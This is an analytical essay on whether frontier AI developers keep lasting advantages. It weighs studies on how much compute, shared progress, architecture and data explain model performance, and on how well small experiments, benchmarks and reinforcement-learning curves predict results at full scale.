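Critics of the view that no advantage lasts say it mostly concerns fixed levels of capability, while developers compete over a frontier that keeps advancing. By the time a rival matches today's best model, customers with the hardest work will probably have moved on to a better one. How much this helps the leader depends on how many customers need the best model.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks, including coding, that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. It describes a widespread worry that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, models will become interchangeable and frontier developers' profit margins will collapse. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks under eight hours. It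 estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months on task length, so the best closed model handles tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can.

Mozilla also finds that the task length open models can handle is doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, though, and Epoch AI's broader index doesn't show the gap narrowing. On that index, open models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to October 2025.

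The sceptics' case also assumes that leaders and followers will keep improving at similar speeds. Their speeds could diverge if AI takes over much of the research, because a developer can use its best model internally months before its rivals have anything as good. A short lead could then help it build a longer one, and comparisons of released models would be slow to show the widening gap.

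## How much of the difference between models compute and architecture explain

If no advantage lasts, it should matter little who trained a model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the models' performance came from compute, how much from progress that all developers shared, and how much from "secret sauce", their name for techniques that only one developer has.

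### Turning test scores into compute factors

Most of the models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face tested open-weight models under the same conditions until March 2025. Mertens and colleagues added closed models from other sources and calculated training compute with the rule of six. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, and corrected the scores for guessing.

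Because a score can't exceed 100%, they converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect is how much better models scored in a later period than in the first year of the data, given the same compute and developer. Mertens and colleagues treat it as shared progress. The developer effect is the part of a model's performance that depends on who trained it, after accounting for compute and date. They measure it relative to a group of small developers. The model effect is whatever remains. The slope of 0.789 means ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to about 69%.

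The equation also lets them express any effect as a multiple of compute. A period effect δ raises a score as much as multiplying compute by M, where 0.789 × log₁₀(M) = δ. For the last period, δ is 0.692:

M = 10^(0.692/0.789) = 10^0.877 ≈ 7.5

By this estimate, a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times the compute to match a model from late 2024.

Small changes in the inputs can change such a factor a lot, because the formula divides the period effect by the slope and then raises ten to the power of the result. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to the 122 models from ten major developers, the slope was 0.885 and the period effect was 0.307. These values give a factor of 2.2, which can't be distinguished from no progress. For the 61 of those models with the most compute, the same formula gives a factor of 51.

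### What the 32% and the 80–90% measure

Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models. Developer effects explain about 14%, and shared progress over time explains about 7%. They calculated these shares by adding compute, period and developer to their equation in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit. The remaining 47% comes from differences between models that the equation can't explain.

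That large remainder is partly due to the mix of models on the leaderboard, which included 770 built on 211 base models, often by fine-tuning. The data list the same compute for every version of a base model, so compute can't explain why those versions score differently. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45% and the unexplained part falls to 36%.

The second number, 80–90%, applies only to the best models. Mertens and colleagues took the top scorers of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each model's log-odds among the terms of the equation. Compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

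These shares depend on the baseline chosen for compute, since the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published shares match a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used for GPT-4.5 by any estimate. With a baseline of 10^21 FLOP, the shares would be 62% and 84%.

The change from one model to the other is more informative because it doesn't depend on the starting point. The top score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the difference between OpenAI and Meta, and −1.3 to the models themselves. By this estimate, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 did worse than their equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size.

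This comparison covers a roughly 5,000-fold range of compute, but companies competing for the lead in the same month are much closer together. At a slope of 0.789, doubling compute raises a score from 50% to 56%. OpenAI's estimated 36% lead over Anthropic in total capacity in 2025 would have added less than three points, even if all of it had gone into a larger final training run. Model effects are much larger. Among models from the same developer and period, one at the 90th percentile of these effects scores as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute, which is the difference between a score of 50% and one of 78%. Compute could therefore explain most of the frontier's progress over two years but little of which company was ahead at any given time.

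### How much depends on estimated compute

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues put it at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, based on figures from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain.

This figure looks far too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the run took between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 7 to 32 times less than that figure. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, released in February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had in total.

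The result also depends on the slope, which falls to 0.467 among the 61 major-developer models with the most compute. Extra compute therefore seems to improve performance less at the top of the range. The table shows how much of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 compute explains with each slope, using both the study's compute figure and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, near the middle of Epoch AI's range.

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Slope | Log-odds gained from compute | Share of the total gain |
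|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.789 | 2.9 | 115% |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.789 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.467 | 1.7 | 68% |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.467 | 1.2 | 47% |

These checks are rough because correcting the compute figures would also change the slopes. If the largest models used less compute than the study assumes, the true slope is probably steeper, which would raise the lower shares. Compute is still the largest contributor in most versions, but the claim that it explains the entire improvement depends on a doubtful figure for one model.

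Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.ai, and concluded that compute still dominated. The highest-scoring model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%. They give its training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the rule of six if all 671 billion parameters are counted. But only 37 billion are active for any token, and counting only those gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18 times less.

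The correction reduces compute's share of the improvement from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3 from about four fifths to roughly a quarter. The total improvement is 1.8 in log-odds. Compute contributes 1.5 of that on the study's figures, but only about 0.5 with the active parameters and the same slope. Most of the improvement would then have come from better methods and data, including the mixture-of-experts design itself. The check was meant to show that the result doesn't rely on guesses about closed models, but with the correction it favours research ideas over compute.

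### What the developer effects contain

Of the study's estimates, the developer effects come closest to measuring which developers have better methods. The table converts them to compute factors with the same formula as before. A factor of 10 means that a developer gets as much from its compute as the small developers would get from ten times that amount.

| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor |
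|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Qwen | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

The order puts Nvidia and Microsoft at the top and DeepSeek, known for its efficiency, at the bottom, so it doesn't look like a ranking of frontier developers. DeepSeek ranks so low at least partly because the way the study counts parameters overstates its models' compute, which makes the company look inefficient.

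The estimates for the companies that matter most to this question are too imprecise to use. OpenAI's effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, so a 95% interval runs from a compute factor of 0.2 to about 550. Anthropic's interval is almost as wide. Neither effect can be distinguished from zero or from the other. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI seem to have had no more than three models each in the data. Their models also used far more compute than most of the others, so any error in the slope causes a large error in their developer effects.

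Microsoft's factor of 60 is precise but hard to interpret. If it held at every scale, Microsoft could have matched OpenAI's best model with about a sixth of the compute and taken the lead. Among the 61 largest models, however, Microsoft's effect is slightly below those of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Nvidia falls from first place to last in this group, and the formula implies that OpenAI is nearly 700,000 times as efficient as Nvidia, which is implausible. The factors seem to reflect the particular models each company released more than any lasting skill.

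Microsoft may have scored high because its small models trained on data close to the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied how much this can affect comparisons in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean preparing a model for the kind of question on a test, for example by including multiple-choice exercises in its training data. They don't consider this cheating, because the model never sees the test's own questions.

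The researchers compared 56 base models, which developers had trained on text but not yet fine-tuned. At equal compute, the models trained after November 2023 beat the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the gap fell to half a point on both tests.

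The researchers also created the gap themselves by giving the practice material to only some of the older models, which then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the others. On two other tests, newer and older models did equally well until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, and then the newer models did better. Some model families looked much better than others before all the models had the same practice, but not afterwards.

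Measuring how much of Microsoft's factor this explains would require fine-tuning its models and their rivals in the same way and rerunning the regression. But it may explain much of the 7.5-fold shared progress. The period effect was already 0.702 in the middle period, which began in October 2023, and was 0.692 in the last. All the measured progress therefore came at about the time when, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, developers began describing such practices in their reports.

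A second explanation is that some small models benefit from compute that the study doesn't count. Epoch AI points out that developers often use a large model to write training data for a small one, and researchers then usually count only the small model's compute. Microsoft's Phi models, which relied heavily on synthetic data, are an example.

For Nvidia, the missing compute can be worked out. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, from 10^23.1 FLOP for a Google model to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia didn't train Minitron from scratch. As Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, explain, they started with a finished model of 15.6 billion parameters, removed the parts that mattered least, and trained what was left to imitate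 the original. The retraining used 94 billion tokens, which accounts for the 10^21.4 FLOP:

6 × 4.2 × 10^9 × 94 × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21

The original model had been through 8 trillion tokens:

6 × 15.6 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^23

Minitron took a fiftieth of the Google model's compute if the original is excluded, but six times as much if it is included. Not all of the original's compute should be attributed to one small model, because Nvidia also released the original and made a second small model from it. A more sensible measure is the total compute for the family of three models, which Muralidharan and colleagues report that their method cut by a factor of 1.8. That saving is useful, but a developer must train a large model first to get it.

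### Where good evaluation would show up

The regression has no variable for how well a developer evaluates its models. The benefit of good internal tests appears in the developer effect if they help all of a company's models, or in the model effect if they help with only one release. Some of the benefit could also be attributed to compute, because developers save their largest runs for the recipes that tested best.

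The equation also omits research compute, since it includes only the compute that went into each model. A company that ran ten times as many experiments and found a better recipe would therefore seem to have better secret sauce. A large developer effect would be consistent with better evaluation, better research ideas, or more compute for experiments. The 14% and 47% shares are compatible with evaluation mattering a lot, but they are not evidence that it does.

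To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how much compute each developer used on experiments and how well its early tests predicted final results, but developers don't publish either.

### How much of past progress came from architecture

The regression treats architecture as part of shared progress or secret sauce. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements more directly. They retrained small models, each time replacing one component with an older version, and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, the activation function (which shapes each unit's output) and the way the model tracks word order.

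Most individual changes saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain at the smallest scale. Adding estimates from other studies for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenization brings the total to about 76-fold.

That is tiny compared with the standard historical estimate. Anson Ho and colleagues had found in 2024, from records of hundreds of published models, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the discrepancy with gains that grow with scale. In their experiments, the loss above the unavoidable minimum falls as C^−0.093 for a modern Transformer and as C^−0.067 for an LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to:

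C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39

The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so it rises about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate that the move from the LSTM to an early Transformer was worth a factor of 352. The move from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to that of Hoffmann and colleagues was worth another 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Multiplied together, these give roughly their published total of 3,360. The first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale:

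log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Only the first of those two changes is architectural, and it alone makes up 72%. The second came from more careful measurement. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its value from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the older advice until then, though some may not have.

The figure of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Llama 2 70B, and the final runs took three days on eight chips. As Epoch AI notes, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers had to extend their curves more than 100,000-fold, which magnifies any error in the exponents. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With a looser method, it ranged from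 17 to more than two million.

The 22,000-fold estimate falls within the narrower of those ranges, but this is weak confirmation because the estimate is itself very uncertain. It corresponds to roughly threefold progress a year. Recalculated on newer data, the 95% interval is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Ho, who now writes for Epoch AI, accepts a serious criticism from the researcher Parker Whitfill that the study assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given time. If developers with better methods also tended to train larger models, the analysis may fail to separate the two effects, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

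Even if the 88% figure is right, it explains little about who leads now, because every frontier developer has used some version of the Transformer for years. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that measured progress depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts Transformers appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, simply because developers keep making them larger, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at about a factor of two. The second comparison is more relevant to competition between today's companies.

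Gundlach and colleagues also trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments leave out most of the contribution of better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that, from 2019 to 2025, improved data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 at 10^19 FLOP, while improved model recipes gave 3.7. Those models were small too, and Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. They also think many architectural changes helped mainly by making very large runs possible without crashes or runaway errors, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

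Architecture's share of recent progress could therefore be larger or smaller than estimated. The small experiments may understate the value of changes that help only at large scale, while the largest estimate depends on one shared invention and a very long extrapolation.

### What changed with reasoning models

These studies mostly describe models that answered straight away. In September 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of these models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute the models use while answering. When the researchers included them, the split for all models stayed the same, but performance at the frontier depended less on compute.

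GPT-5 was probably the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Before reasoning training, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training lets a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

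The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between tests, so it is only a rough guide. On the scale Mertens and colleagues use, it would equal 0.789 in log-odds, slightly more than all the shared progress they measured over two years.

OpenAI could have applied the same reasoning training to GPT-4.5, or given a smaller model enough of it to use the same amount of compute. Epoch AI thinks it did neither because both would have taken too long. Reasoning training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. It also needs a supply of good practice tasks, which OpenAI didn't yet have. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. If this account is right, OpenAI was limited by time, practice tasks and compute for experiments, and a larger final training run would not have removed any of those limits.

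The reduction in compute was also limited to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI considers it likely that GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. A regression on final training compute would attribute GPT-5's gains to proprietary techniques, although part of the cause was probably extra compute that the regression omits.

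In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and didn't clearly beat them. With a slope of 0.789, tripling compute raises a score of 50% only to 59%, so much of the improvement in that period must have come from better methods and data.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at 1% of the main training's compute would match it in eight months, after which each further increase costs as much as enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. A new method can put a developer ahead with little compute at first, but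 once everyone has scaled it up, the size of the compute budget matters again.

It is also unclear whether better algorithms or better data deserve the credit for reasoning models, though neither explanation involves a new architecture. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* calls the reinforcement learning behind these models a real algorithmic advance, but also in large part an advance in data, because better text had produced base models that solved enough problems on their own for the training to reinforce those successes.

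Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) included some of these models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used the same leaderboard and tested about 2,400 more open-weight models released up to March 2026, including the Qwen3 family and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether that limit held for later models, but they didn't compare developers.

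The limit held well on four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro, and later models beat it about as often as the researchers expected. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. The change is most striking for models with 13 billion parameters. Over the whole period, the best of them went from an estimated 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

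Zhang and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared base models with finished ones. On MMLU-Pro, the base models already scored close to the best results for their level of compute, so post-training could add little. In mathematics and in following instructions, they scored far below the best results. MMLU-Pro mostly tests knowledge, which models learn in the main training, so compute will explain more in a study based on it than in a study of skills that models learn later. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, explaining about three quarters of the difference between models. But shared progress was 11-fold rather than 7.5-fold, and the gap in efficiency between a developer's better and worse models was 186-fold rather than 41-fold.

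In mathematics, the limit rose among models with a lot of pre-training compute but hardly changed among the rest. Better post-training seems to have helped most when the base model was already strong, so compute and methods were not simply substitutes. Zhang and colleagues count only pre-training compute, so a developer that used ten times as much compute as its rivals on reinforcement learning would appear to have found a better method.

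## Whether small experiments and tests predict results at full scale

Developers choose the recipe for a large run from experiments that use a tiny fraction of its compute. If they can usually pick the right recipe this way, a developer with careful tests and few chips can learn nearly as much as one with a huge cluster. But if small experiments often lead them to the wrong recipe, only developers that have enough compute to test at close to full size find out what works.

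### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company could not tune such a large run by trial and error, so it built training software that behaved predictably as models grew. It trained a series of small models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

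OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately by extending a curve in which loss falls as training compute grows, toward a minimum that no amount of compute can remove. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any of the run's results, and measured the loss on internal code kept out of the training data. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve some of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

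OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's performance support the use of small experiments, since a hundred runs at a ten-thousandth of the compute together use only 1% as much as the final run. But OpenAI was predicting the result of a recipe it had already chosen. A developer choosing between two recipes needs to know which will have the lower loss at full scale, and the difference may be very small. OpenAI also claimed to predict only "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance.

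### Choosing training data with small models

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small models predict which training data will work best for larger ones. The researchers trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and repeated each combination from three random starting points, for a total of 1,050 models. The recipes were well-known collections of text, mixtures of them, and versions with stricter or looser filtering. Developers rarely learn how the recipes they reject would have performed at full size, but this study trained every recipe at the largest size, so it could check whether the best recipe for small models was also the best for large ones.

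There are 300 possible pairs of 25 recipes. When the researchers ranked the recipes by the scores of models with 150 million parameters, they got the winner at 1 billion parameters right for about 80% of the pairs. Each model saw 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size, and the smaller model needs only about 2% of the larger one's compute. Under the assumptions of the earlier selection formula, a test with correlation r picks the better of two candidates with this probability:

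accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to an r of 0.81, almost the same as that of the better test in that example. The weaker test, with an r of 0.4, would have an accuracy of 63%.

The reliability of the predictions depended heavily on the benchmark. Scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave reliable predictions with 100,000 times less compute than the target. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were almost useless for prediction until the large models were well into training.

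The scoring method also mattered. On the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, ranking recipes by the number of correct solutions was little better than guessing. Ranking them by the probability the model gave to a correct solution, as the Olmo team did, raised the accuracy of predictions to about 80%. With such measures, models of about 10 million parameters, trained with 0.01% of the target's compute, could predict results on several benchmarks, including MMLU, with more than 80% accuracy. The change did not help with two mathematics benchmarks, and for models close to the target size, the share of correct answers was the better guide.

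Magnusson and colleagues also tried fitting a curve to each recipe's results at several model sizes, then choosing the recipe with the best predicted score. None of the eight versions they tried beat ranking the recipes at a single size for the same compute. Curve fitting should in principle work better, because a ranking at one size cannot show that one recipe will overtake another at larger sizes. The recipes' curves often seemed to cross, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from random variation.

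The 80% figure covers about a 45-fold increase in compute, and a frontier developer has to predict across a much larger one. The largest models in the study used no more than 7 × 10^20 FLOP, about 700,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The 25 recipes also varied widely in quality, which makes many of the comparisons easy. Choosing between two good filters is harder, though a developer loses less by choosing wrong. The study took about 820,000 H100-hours, or $1.6 million at two dollars an hour, so most universities could not afford to check small experiments even at this scale.

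### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, investigated why some benchmarks lead to better decisions than others. They used two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints ÷ their average score

Signal measures how widely a benchmark's scores differ between models trained with similar amounts of compute. Noise measures how much a single model's score fluctuates near the end of its training. Neither predicted the accuracy of decisions well by itself, but their ratio explained 63% of its variation between benchmarks. HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, has little noise, but different recipes get very similar scores on it. Scores on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, differ more between recipes but also fluctuate more. They covered a range of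 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters.

A range of 1.7 points over 30 checkpoints is about what a standard deviation of 0.4 points would produce. Suppose recipe B is truly 0.3 points better than recipe A, and a developer compares one checkpoint of each. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that B gets the higher score is:

P = Φ(d ÷ (σ√2))

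Here d is the true difference, σ is the standard deviation of each score, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The √2 appears because both scores fluctuate. With d = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, P is 70%, so the developer picks the worse recipe 30% of the time.

| Measurement | d | σ | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 0.3 | 0.40 | 70% |
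| Average of ten checkpoints | 0.3 | 0.13 | 95% |
| One checkpoint, better half of the questions | 0.6 | 0.57 | 77% |
| One checkpoint, smoother measure | 0.3 | 0.15 | 92% |

Averaging ten checkpoints divides σ by √10 if their errors are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so their errors are correlated and the actual reduction is smaller.

The third row covers the case where half the questions are so easy or so hard that both recipes do equally well on them. Dropping these questions doubles the difference between the recipes' scores. It also raises σ by a factor of √2, because each score is now based on half as many questions, so the difference relative to σ grows by a factor of √2.

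The last row scores models by the probability they give the correct answer instead of by the number of correct answers. When correct answers are counted, a model that gives the right answer 49% and a wrong one 51% gets no credit, and a tiny change in the model can turn that into full credit even though the probability barely moves. The example assumes that scoring by probability reduces σ to 0.15 and leaves the difference between the recipes the same.

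Heineman and colleagues tried all three remedies on real benchmarks, and each helped. Some subsets with fewer than half of a benchmark's questions supported better decisions than the full set. Less noisy benchmarks also made it easier to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model from much smaller models, although noise explained only 43% of the variation in the prediction errors.

Averaging checkpoints can't correct for a lucky or unlucky run, because all the checkpoints come from the same run. Magnusson and colleagues found that when a run is repeated from different starting points, its scores can vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks, even at the largest size they tested. If this standard deviation is only 0.5 points in the example, the developer's chance of choosing B falls to 63% with one checkpoint and 66% with an average of ten. Training each recipe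 three times raises it to 76% but triples the compute needed. Good statistics can therefore replace some compute, but a developer that wants to detect very small improvements still needs chips for repeated runs.

### Predicting abilities from loss

Loss is easier to predict than the score on any particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. After a suitable transformation, the relationship closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also produce a completely different trend.

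A multiple-choice question shows how this can happen. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 5% and the most likely wrong answer 6%, while a larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability, so its loss on that answer is lower, but it still gets the question wrong. If many questions are like this, accuracy stays flat for a long time and then rises quickly once the right answers become more likely than the wrong ones, and a curve fitted to the flat part would not predict the rise.

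Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They predicted benchmark scores directly from the training budget, without predicting the loss first. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular benchmarks and extrapolated better than earlier methods.

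These results may conflict less than they seem to. The Apple team kept that ratio fixed, whereas the 39% comes from many different experiments. A developer with a settled recipe can probably forecast how well a larger version will perform, which helps it decide whether the run is worth the money. Choosing between recipes is harder because each change may alter the curve the developer relies on.

### The trouble with badly tuned experiments

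Small experiments may predict poorly partly because of how researchers run them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each training step moves the parameters. With four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 16 they could not estimate one reliably, and with 64 it was visible but predicted poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256.

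Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer that tries four random combinations therefore has a 72% chance of missing the good ones at the smaller size and a 27% chance at the larger. If it compares two architectures this way, one may do worse only because its settings were worse.

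The extra tuning is practical because the models are so small. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. As a trial, Lourie and colleagues tested whether a Transformer should normalise its numbers before or after each main step, an architectural question that had occupied researchers for almost three years. They trained about 1,500 models, which together used roughly as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters, and found that normalising before each step worked better. The field eventually reached the same conclusion, although the team knew the answer in advance.

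The result depended on how far the curves were extended. When each design had its own minimum loss, the curves implied that normalising afterwards would overtake normalising first at sizes larger than those tested. When the two designs shared a minimum, normalising first stayed ahead.

Long-range predictions depend heavily on the assumed minimum loss. Suppose a model's loss is 3.00 with one unit of compute and 2.80 with ten. Power laws with minimums of 1.7 and 2.0 both fit these points exactly. At 100 units, their predictions differ by only 0.009, which random variation could easily hide. At 100,000 units, they predict losses of 2.26 and 2.33, and closing that gap would take at least four times the compute. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise developers to compare designs close to the sizes they have measured, rather than simply pick the one with the lowest extrapolated loss.

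Their method also applies only to changes in the model. Models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities when their loss is equal, so loss is a good guide to which architecture is better. This relationship does not hold when the data differs. Small experiments are therefore more reliable for comparing architectures than for comparing data, even though data may have contributed more to recent progress. The 80% accuracy in *DataDecide* shows that small experiments can still help with data if the developer measures performance on tasks instead of loss.

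### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Developers have had less practice at predicting the results of reinforcement learning than of the main training on text. Dhillon, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to find out whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added their work, writes as:

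r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and r(C) is the reward, such as the share of problems the model solves. The reward starts at r₀ and approaches a ceiling, A. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The formula separates a method's speed from its ceiling, which can be confused in a short test. Suppose two methods both start at 20% and have B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 70% but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

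| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 11,000 | 57% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 68% |

A developer that stops at 1,000 hours will reject the method that does better in a long run. Real design choices can create this problem. According to the survey, letting the model write longer answers or training on larger batches of attempts slows early progress but raises the performance the model can eventually reach.

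Fitting a curve helps only if the run has gone far enough. When C is much smaller than M, the formula is approximately:

r(C) ≈ r₀ + (A − r₀) × (C/M)^B

Before the curve starts to bend, a high ceiling with slow progress looks the same as a low ceiling with fast progress, because only the combination of A and M affects the result. The developer has to keep training until the curve bends to tell them apart.

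In their longest test, Dhillon and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued training to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted results up to 45,000. In both cases the later results followed the curve closely. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems were not used in training, also rose steadily.

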